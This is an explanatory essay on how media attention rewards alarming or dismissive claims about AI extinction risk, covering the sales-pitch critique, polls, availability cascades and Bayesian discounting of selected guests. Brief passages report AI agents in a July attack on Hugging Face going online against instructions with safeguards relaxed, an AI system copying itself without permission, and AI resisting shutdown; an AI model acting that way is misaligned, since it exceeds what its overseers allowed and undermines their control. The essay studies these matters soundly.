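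Bender complains that the convention often fails. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball reports her view that journalists listen credulously to industry insiders and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Ball cites the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Geoffrey Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only express shock. These complaints are compatible with the arithmetic above, because the few sceptics editors call may get a lot of airtime even though being introduced as sceptics makes them sound less authoritative than the people they contradict.

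Coverage of climate change provides older evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first view.

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians*, Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling (2019) searched about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change for the names of 386 prominent contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists. Contrarians are people who publicly reject or play down mainstream findings about the climate. They appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists did. In mainstream outlets alone,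 the difference was 1%.

The gap between those two results matters for AI. If the contrarians' lead came mainly from quoting both sides, it should have been largest in traditional newspapers, where that convention is strongest. Most of it came from other outlets, including blogs and partisan sites that made no attempt at balance. Newspapers still overrepresented the contrarians, despite the 1% figure. The scientists had published and been cited much more, so nearly equal visibility gave each contrarian far more attention than their scientific work would have earned.

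The study has a serious weakness in how it chose the two groups. Petersen and colleagues took the contrarians, some of whom were politicians or business people, largely from lists of people already known for opposing mainstream climate science. These included a database kept by the campaigning website DeSmog and lists of speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. They chose the scientists by their citations, and many highly cited scientists never speak to a reporter. A study that compared 386 regular podcast guests with 386 highly cited AI researchers would also find that the guests were more visible, whatever either group thought.

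A count of names also includes articles that criticise the person named, so some of the contrarians' visibility came from journalists debunking them. Some of the people listed, including the climate scientist Judith Curry, rejected the label "contrarian". After complaints, the journal, *Nature Communications*, took down the supplementary file that identified individuals.

The comparison with AI is limited because climate contrarians depart from an overwhelming scientific consensus, while AI researchers are divided. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. Someone who put the chance at 0% and someone who put it at 90% would both count as contrarians. Climate contrarians also contradict scientists, who rarely sell anything, while people who dismiss AI catastrophe often contradict warnings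 from company executives, whom the public has other reasons to distrust.

Researchers could adapt the method to AI and avoid its main flaw by choosing the people before counting their quotations. With permission from a few hundred survey participants, they could record each one's stated probability and number of citations, then count how often the press quotes them. Suppose those who answered 0% were quoted three times as often as similarly cited colleagues who answered 10%, and those who answered 90% were quoted six times as often. Then 3 and 6 would be measured attention weights that could replace the invented ones in the model of selection.

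### "It's a sales pitch"

The dismissal that spread most visibly in September and October 2026 was that warnings of extinction are meant to advertise the product. Andrew Ng made this argument in 2024, and New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a version of it in 2023, after Elon Musk and others signed the letter calling for a pause. Altman came close to it in a 2015 joke. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes him saying that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

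Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the mildest version. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares publicly at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and he thinks extinction warnings contribute to the pitch, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He also says the risks can be real, so his essay isn't a dismissal, although people can use it as one.

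Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applying the term "criti-hype" to people inside AI companies. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly thinking of academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. For example, a critic might accept a social media company's claim that it can control what people buy, then denounce the company for doing so. This lends credibility to the company's claim and gives the critic a more exciting subject.

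He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its behaviour in terms of goals because this predicts what it will do, but he thinks they then mistake those goals for real causes that could generate new ones, such as self-preservation. He also says companies use the risk to justify building AI, claiming that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his conclusion that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation from present harms, such as lower wages and the water and energy that data centres use.

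Seymour's thermostat comparison only partly supports his argument. A thermostat has no desires, but a faulty one can still overheat a house. If describing a system as having goals correctly predicts that it will get around restrictions, the people relying on those restrictions have a problem whether or not the system wants anything. Seymour would reply that engineers chose the restrictions and the tools. In his account of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's programs did what the company had set them up to do, with their safeguards relaxed. Phillips stresses that humans had told the agents not to go online. Both accounts can be accurate, but neither establishes how dangerous later systems will be.

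Seymour was more dismissive on X than in his Jacobin essay. Phillips quotes him writing on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had been using it as a "PR game" for more than a decade. In the essay, he says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He had more room for qualifications in the essay, but writers also have a reason to leave them out when a feed ranks posts by engagement.

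The admission about sincerity matters because there are at least two sales-pitch arguments. One is that people issue warnings to make sales. The other is that warnings increase sales whatever the speaker intended. Seymour's essay and Serazio's both rely mainly on the second, so showing that a speaker is sincere doesn't refute either essay. But both then need evidence that warnings do increase sales.

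### What investors and customers would have to believe

A warning works as a pitch to investors only if it convinces them that AI will be more powerful than they thought, and they expect that power to make the company money before any disaster or government restriction. The possibility of regulation should put off a selfish investor, but the possibility of extinction needn't, because they would die whether or not they had bought the shares.

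Suppose an investor thinks an AI company will be worth $1 trillion if its technology becomes extremely capable and $200 billion if it doesn't, with even odds. The investor sees a 10% chance of strict rules that would halve the company's value, so the company is worth $570 billion on average. Then the company's own researchers warn of extinction. The investor raises the chance of extreme capability to 60% and the chance of strict rules to 25%, which increases the company's value by $25 billion, to $595 billion. If the chance of strict rules instead rose above about 32%, the warning would have lowered the company's value.

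Another investor is already 90% sure that the technology will become extremely capable. The same warning raises that only to 91%, while the chance of strict rules still rises from 10% to 25%. To that investor, the company's value falls from $874 billion to $812 billion. On these invented numbers, the pitch works on people who doubt AI is powerful and backfires with those who don't. It would have made more sense in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, than in 2026, when investors could look at the products.

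A plain boast about capability would avoid the second effect, so the warning must have some other advantage, most plausibly credibility. Buyers expect companies to praise their products, and may give more weight to a frightened employee who seems to be speaking against the company's interests. This would work best if the fear were genuine, or at least seemed genuine.

Warnings of catastrophe are less likely to win over customers. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) imagines a salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but will leave the family unable to work and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would throw the salesman out and call the FBI. The comparison slightly misses Serazio's point, because a customer who thinks the warning is exaggerated may dismiss the danger and still believe the product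 is powerful. But the developers fear that they can't reliably control the system, and a bank that wants software to handle its customers' accounts has good reason to care about that.

A more sensible pitch would be that AI is dangerous and one company is more careful than the rest. That could attract cautious customers to Anthropic, which presents itself as such a company. But Coxon's thread, the most successful warning of 2026, accused Anthropic of racing and gambling along with OpenAI, so it was poor advertising for Anthropic.

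### Money, share prices and unpopularity

Supporters of the argument often point out that investment followed warnings, but this is nearly worthless as evidence because AI companies have been issuing warnings and raising money almost continuously. If a company's leaders give a warning every month and it raises money twice a year, every funding round will follow a warning by a month or less, even if no investor heard one. QOSHE's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a column from *The New Republic*, says that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". Serazio notes that the 2023 pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. ChatGPT's success, four months before the letter, gave investors a much more obvious reason to invest.

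The clearest short-term movement in share prices was a fall in AI stocks during the September warnings, which Lennard (2026) mentions in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. One fall proves little, because many things affect share prices at once and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Warnings could raise the value of those two companies while lowering that of others. Lennard's argument doesn't depend on share prices, because she thinks talk of extinction is a convenient distraction for the companies, whatever their leaders believe.

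Critics also disagree about what the companies would want before selling shares to the public. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that a slowdown might give some of them more time to raise profits first, but the Los Angeles Times column warns that investors nervous about regulation could bring valuations down. The timing of a warning is therefore not enough to support a theory that can explain both a call for regulation and a fear of it.

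Public opinion is hard to reconcile with a successful sales campaign. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reports a Pew Research survey in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society, 40% bad, and 31% equally good and bad. Serazio himself calls the technology deeply unpopular. He has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. The companies seem to choose reassurance when they pay for advertising. His argument could still hold for investors and corporate buyers, who don't need the approval of people living near data centres.

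Yet some investors complain about the warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were a pitch to investors. In August 2026, before Coxon's resignation, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had helped to turn Americans against data centres, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that Amodei said his messages were about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and blamed the backlash on a lack of trust in companies and governments.

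David Sacks, a venture capitalist, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should not be "making the public afraid that they're doing a bad job". A month earlier he had replied to Amodei that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write rules that suit them. In his view, then, the warnings hurt the industry's reputation and may also help its largest companies. Both could be true if the rules burden small competitors more than Anthropic. But an executive who used warnings this way would be trying to win regulation, not sell a product, and would have to accept some lost sales.

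Sacks, Baker and Sankar have interests too. Sankar's company sells AI that he describes as a practical route to American prosperity. If a seller's interest is a reason to doubt alarming statements, it is equally a reason to doubt reassuring ones, and sellers use reassurance much more often than alarm.

Researchers could test the effect directly by showing 1,000 people who buy software for their companies the same description of an AI product, and telling half of them that its developers fear human extinction. If 30% of the warned group and 25% of the others asked for a trial, the sales-pitch argument would have its first solid evidence. If the figures were reversed, Smith would be right. The same design would work for investors, who could state how much they would pay for a share.

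### People with nothing to sell

Phillips's main objection is that many warnings come from outside the industry, including from independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. His examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the AI Security Institute, a British government agency. These are good evidence that concern about AI isn't just marketing, but weaker evidence of concern about extinction, since Bailey was warning about the banking system. The warnings about extinction that come closest to being disinterested are from people like Hinton and Coxon, who gave up jobs in the industry. But both gained a large audience, and Coxon has shares in OpenAI.

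The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe also can't have begun as an advertisement for chatbots, because people held it before any company had one to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years by then, and Seymour notes that concern about extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Companies may still have found the belief useful later, and may have hired and promoted people who held it.

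Independent warnings don't refute the claim that warning of catastrophe promotes AI, whatever the speaker's motive. If a professor with no shares in AI companies says that AI could kill everyone, investors may conclude that it is powerful, and the professor's honesty would make the message more convincing. Critics who make this claim should object to sincere outsiders as much as to executives. Some do, but their position leaves people who believe in the danger with no acceptable way to mention it.

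Ball's position is more moderate. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he says he doubts the warnings are purely cynical, though they might become a kind of salesmanship. His stronger complaint is that Hubinger never explained how he arrived at 10%, and that journalists didn't ask. This criticism would apply even if no company profited from the warnings, and Hubinger could answer it by giving his reasons.

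The sales-pitch argument has also drawn criticism from the left, where it is most popular. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object to calling everything about AI a bubble, a con or an advertisement. They point to visas that governments have revoked because an AI tool flagged someone's speech. A system can do that kind of damage even if it is far less capable than its makers claim.

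### Where the two ends match

Alarm and dismissal both bring airtime, subscriptions and support from people with a political aim. Alarm can also flatter an audience for being brave enough to face the truth, and dismissal can flatter it for being too clever to be fooled. Ball thinks predictions of doom and of utopia will always attract more clicks than the view that AI is a useful tool that also produces rubbish. If so, moderates have the most to gain from changing position, and they could move either way.

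The biggest difference is that dismissal usually needs a warning to respond to. Coxon's thread started a news story, and Seymour, Bode and Serazio then wrote about it. More warnings therefore create more openings for dismissal, and an editor has little reason to publish an essay calling them marketing in a month without any. Zitron depends less on warnings because he makes his own predictions about AI companies' finances.

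Much of the funding for warnings about AI catastrophe comes from donors who fear one, while companies and investors have a commercial reason to fund reassurance. Investors benefit if legislators think regulation can wait, even if the public doesn't believe that the risk is zero.

Nobody has measured how much attention dismissal gets compared with a moderate statement by someone equally well known. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether public debate is closer to the model in which attention rewards only alarm or the one in which it rewards both extremes. There is also no good study of whether dismissive speakers become more extreme as their audiences grow. Zitron's newsletter would be a convenient place to start, since he had published more than 800,000 words in it by the end of 2024 and its subscriber numbers are known for at least two dates.

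## Effects on belief, and how far to discount a loud claim

Unequal reach matters most if it changes what people believe. In experiments, alarming headlines about AI shift readers' beliefs a little, and polls show that worry about an AI catastrophe has grown since 2023, at least among some Americans. It is much harder to tell how much of that growth comes from the loudest speakers. Listeners can still protect themselves by asking how likely they would have been to hear a claim even if it were false.

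### What five headlines change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024 with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

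Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

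Alarm can therefore change beliefs, so the last step in the charge holds to some extent. But Hoes and Gilardi compared alarming headlines with no headlines, so their experiments don't show whether a headline giving a 90% chance of extinction moves readers more than one giving 10%. They also measured the effect of one short reading session, while people who follow the news see hundreds of headlines, including some that ridicule the warnings.

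The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many critics fear. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly increased concern about what AI could do in the present. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter. The drop was 0.42 points out of 10 and narrowly missed significance after correction. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

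Institutions may be easier to distract than readers. A reader can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, but a regulator that assigns six of its ten staff to extinction has only four left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

### A message that spreads but doesn't mobilise

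The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, wants to know which warnings work. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports. In a related test in October 2025, described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18. They asked which message in each set was most and least likely to make the participants do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

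Many people can be worried about a theme that ranks low. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries and found similar shares worried about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). A person who fears both unemployment and extinction may still choose the message about jobs every time. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

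Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a statement as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but meets resistance, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. If they are right, a claim's reach is a poor guide to its influence. They point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the widely reported 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search volume may not reflect belief, though, since people can believe something without searching for it.

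Live argument seems to persuade some people much more than headlines do. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 48 more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their mean probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

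Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, people answered immediately after hearing him, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Ten experts are also too few to support a conclusion. Still, it would make sense for newcomers' views to change most, because they have the least other information to weigh against what they hear. Selection for loud claims would then do the most damage among people who know about AI risk only from the loudest speakers.

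### Polls around September 2026

Jacob Coxon's thread and the news that followed brought the subject of extinction to a huge audience within days. The following week, on 13–15 September, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combines all three groups in its headline, although someone who sees a moderate risk may be closer in view to the typical AI researcher than to someone who is almost certain.

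At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A poll taken only after the warnings can't show whether they changed people's views. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. This time 53% expected more harm, little different from six months earlier.

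The public also didn't simply adopt the loudest speakers' view of the danger. When Quinnipiac asked what concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that in mid-September most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse.

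Comparisons over several years show more change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a series of surveys that ask Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The questions don't mention AI, to avoid suggesting the answer. The share who named AI or something similar was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 participants, chance would rarely produce the last increase. The organisation calls its method rough, partly because some people don't take the questions seriously.

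Worry about less dramatic dangers grew too. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports a Pew Research finding that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. If people are becoming gloomier about AI in general, extinction warnings can't fully explain the rise in fear of extinction.

Even a jump between August and September would have had at least two possible causes. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave people a reason to worry and gave the media a reason to interview worried people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT similarly caused both investment in AI and fear of it.

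### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combine this with social influence. In an availability cascade, people find a belief more plausible because they hear it more often, and some of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still.

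People who know little about a subject may reasonably adopt a view because others seem to hold it, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think.

An informational cascade can make a few opinions look like many. Suppose ten people in turn say whether a technology is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier speakers. The first two have evidence of danger and say so. The third has evidence of safety, but the first two speakers' evidence outweighs it, so the third also says "dangerous". The other seven reason in the same way. An onlooker who took the ten statements as independent would multiply the odds of danger by 2 for each speaker, or 1,024 in total. The right factor is 4, because only the first two statements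 reveal any evidence.

If danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the cascade in this example is right and the technology is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein also say that campaigns that set off cascades often benefit society by drawing attention to neglected problems. So even if the September wave of concern was a cascade, that would explain how the belief spread but wouldn't show that it was mistaken.

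If their theory applies to AI, a vivid event should trigger the process, as the Hugging Face attack may have done. People with information of their own should be harder to persuade, as the self-described experts at Harvard seemed to be. If the cascade is reputational, people should express more worry in front of others than in an anonymous survey. Worry should also keep growing for a while without fresh evidence, because each new believer makes the claim more available to others. Polls in a quiet month would test this last prediction better than polls in September 2026, when new incidents and warnings arrived together.

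The record so far doesn't fit a simple cascade through the whole population. The 2023 statement on extinction risk had famous signatories and worldwide coverage, yet searches for the subject barely changed. The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain by repetition alone, since both have heard much more about AI since 2023. As an alternative to Sunstein's account of risk, *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) proposes that people's cultural values shape what they fear. Kuran and Sunstein could reply that cascades can be local, spreading only among people who share a political outlook.

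Availability cascades can also spread dismissal of AI risk. In *Availability Cascades*, Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the danger, calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include campaigns on behalf of corporations as well as environmental groups. If officials call AI risk a hoax because the president did, or writers call chatbots word-guessing programs because their colleagues do, they are taking part in such a cascade.

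### Whether attention has moved researchers

Media attention might also change the opinions of the surveyed researchers who serve as a baseline. News coverage of AI had multiplied by the time of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, yet the median answer was no higher than in 2016, which is weak evidence against a large effect. The median doubled a year later, but AI systems also improved during that year, and the surveys don't record what participants had read or watched.

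Each round also has largely different participants, so the median can change because of who replies. Suppose half of all researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and nobody changes their mind. In one year, 10% of each half replies. The next year, news coverage makes the more worried half more interested in the subject, and 12% of them reply. The share of answers at 10% or more rises from 50% to about 55%, which looks like a change of opinion. The coverage could also irritate unworried researchers into replying, which would make researchers appear less worried than before.

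Other surveys don't fill the gap. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked researchers about their worries only once, so it can't show whether the news had changed those worries. The latest responses to the AI Impacts survey came too early to reflect *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The AI Doc* or Coxon's resignation.

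A survey that happened to be under way during a media storm would be more informative. If researchers invited a few days after a viral warning gave higher estimates than those invited a few days before, the warning would be the most likely cause, as long as no important technical news came out in the same week. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

### The evidence in a chosen guest

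Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In odds form, applied to hearing a claim, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if the risk is high) ÷ (chance of hearing it if the risk is low)

A claim is therefore evidence of high risk only to the extent that people would hear it more often if the risk were high than if it were low.

In an invented example, 20% of experts would say catastrophe is likely if the risk were high, and 5% would say so if it were low. If a listener picks one expert at random and that expert says catastrophe is likely, the odds that the risk is high rise by a factor of 4 (20 ÷ 5). A listener who had started with a 10% chance that the risk was high, or odds of 1 to 9, would now have odds of 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%.

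Suppose a podcast producer wants an alarming guest and will ask up to 100 independent experts until one says catastrophe is likely. If the risk is high, the search is practically certain to succeed. If the risk is low, each expert still has a 5% chance of saying so, and the probability that all 100 decline is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The producer will find a guest at least 99.4% of the time in either case, so the guest's appearance multiplies the odds that the risk is high by only about 1.006.

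| Experts the producer is willing to ask | Factor by which the odds rise | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.006 | 10.05% |

The rows differ in how much the producer's search had already determined what the audience would hear, even though the guest may be the same person saying the same words in each. Real experts read the same papers and influence one another, so asking 100 of them may be more like asking 20 independent ones. The guest's appearance would then be slightly stronger evidence.

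The calculation is the same for a producer looking for someone to dismiss the danger. Suppose 20% of experts would call the risk negligible if it were low, and 5% would if it were high. Hearing a randomly chosen expert call it negligible should then divide the odds of high risk by 4. If the producer asked up to 100 experts to find one who would say this, hearing that expert should divide the odds by only about 1.006. The audience of a debate between two guests chosen in these ways learns almost nothing about how many experts agree with either.

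The audience would learn much more from the producer's call list. If the first expert on a randomly ordered list says catastrophe is likely, the factor is the full 4. If 19 experts decline to say so before the 20th does, the factor is about 0.15, which is strong evidence that the risk is low, even though the audience hears only the 20th expert.

Most selection is weaker than a search through 100 people. If each alarmed expert gets ten times the airtime of any other expert, about 71% of the airtime is alarming when the risk is high and 34% when it is low. Hearing a random minute of alarm then multiplies the odds that the risk is high by about 2.1, compared with 4 if all experts got equal airtime. The factor would be about 3.1 if alarmed experts got three times the airtime, and about 1.1 if they got 100 times. Nobody has measured the real ratio for AI, so a listener can't calculate an exact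 discount, but can see that stronger selection calls for a larger one.

Hearing the same expert on ten shows should count as hearing one opinion. Even that opinion can stop being evidence if the speaker adapts to what gets attention. Someone who would predict catastrophe for the applause, whatever they believed, is equally likely to do so whether the risk is high or low. Their prediction therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change the listener's estimate of the risk, even if the listener picked the speaker at random.

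### Rewarded claims can be true

A factor of 1.006 leaves the listener's opinion almost unchanged, and it doesn't make the claim less likely. Media rewards would count against a warning only if people heard it more often when it was false than when it was true, and a producer's preference for alarming claims is no reason to expect that. Someone who thought the risk was 10% and then learned that doomsday guests attract large audiences should still think it is 10%.

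Evidence that AI catastrophe gets too much attention wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary, though critics can slip from one conclusion to the other. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That is advice about priorities, which could be sound even if the danger were real but distant.

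The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as proven because the speaker lost something by making it. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people disagree widely about AI. Similarly, being ridiculed for a very high p(doom) doesn't make someone's estimate more accurate.

The discount also applies only to the fact that a speaker appeared and holds a view. If a guest describes an experiment in which an AI system copied itself without permission, the result is just as strong as evidence as it would be in a report nobody read. A valid argument is still valid when a famous person is paid to repeat it, so ignoring it because of how the producer chose the guest would mean losing the most useful part of the interview.

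However, people can also select arguments and data for how alarming they are. A producer might choose the most frightening of 100 experiments, or a researcher might run one experiment 100 times and describe only the run in which the model misbehaved. To judge the result, a listener needs to know how many attempts there were and what happened in the others. That information is much easier to find in a full report than in a clip.

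### Better evidence of what experts think

A survey that approaches experts without knowing their opinions measures how many of them think catastrophe is likely. A producer's search for an alarmed guest loses that information, because a determined producer can find one whether the risk is high or low. In the invented example, if 20 out of 100 randomly chosen experts say catastrophe is likely, the odds of high risk rise by a factor of over a million. If five say so, the odds fall by a factor of about 12,000, and if 11 do, they barely change. These factors are far too large for real surveys, where opinions aren't independent and many people don't reply, but whether the odds rise or fall still depends on how many experts say catastrophe is likely.

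The full distribution of experts' answers is more useful than any single answer. If some experts put the chance of catastrophe at almost zero and others put it at 50%, a listener knows that they seriously disagree and can look for the assumption that divides them.

A record of scored forecasts can show which experts deserve more weight. Philip Tetlock found that fame is a poor substitute for such a record. Short-term accuracy is better evidence of an expert's judgment than a large audience is, though it doesn't prove that the expert is right about extinction.

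The argument is the best evidence for anyone with the time to examine it. A warning may depend on AI systems resisting attempts to shut them down, while a dismissal may depend on companies never giving unreliable systems important work. A listener can look for experiments on shutdown or records of how companies use AI without first deciding whether the speaker is an alarmist or a shill. When the material is too technical, it helps to find the best-informed opponent of the claim and see which step of the argument they reject.
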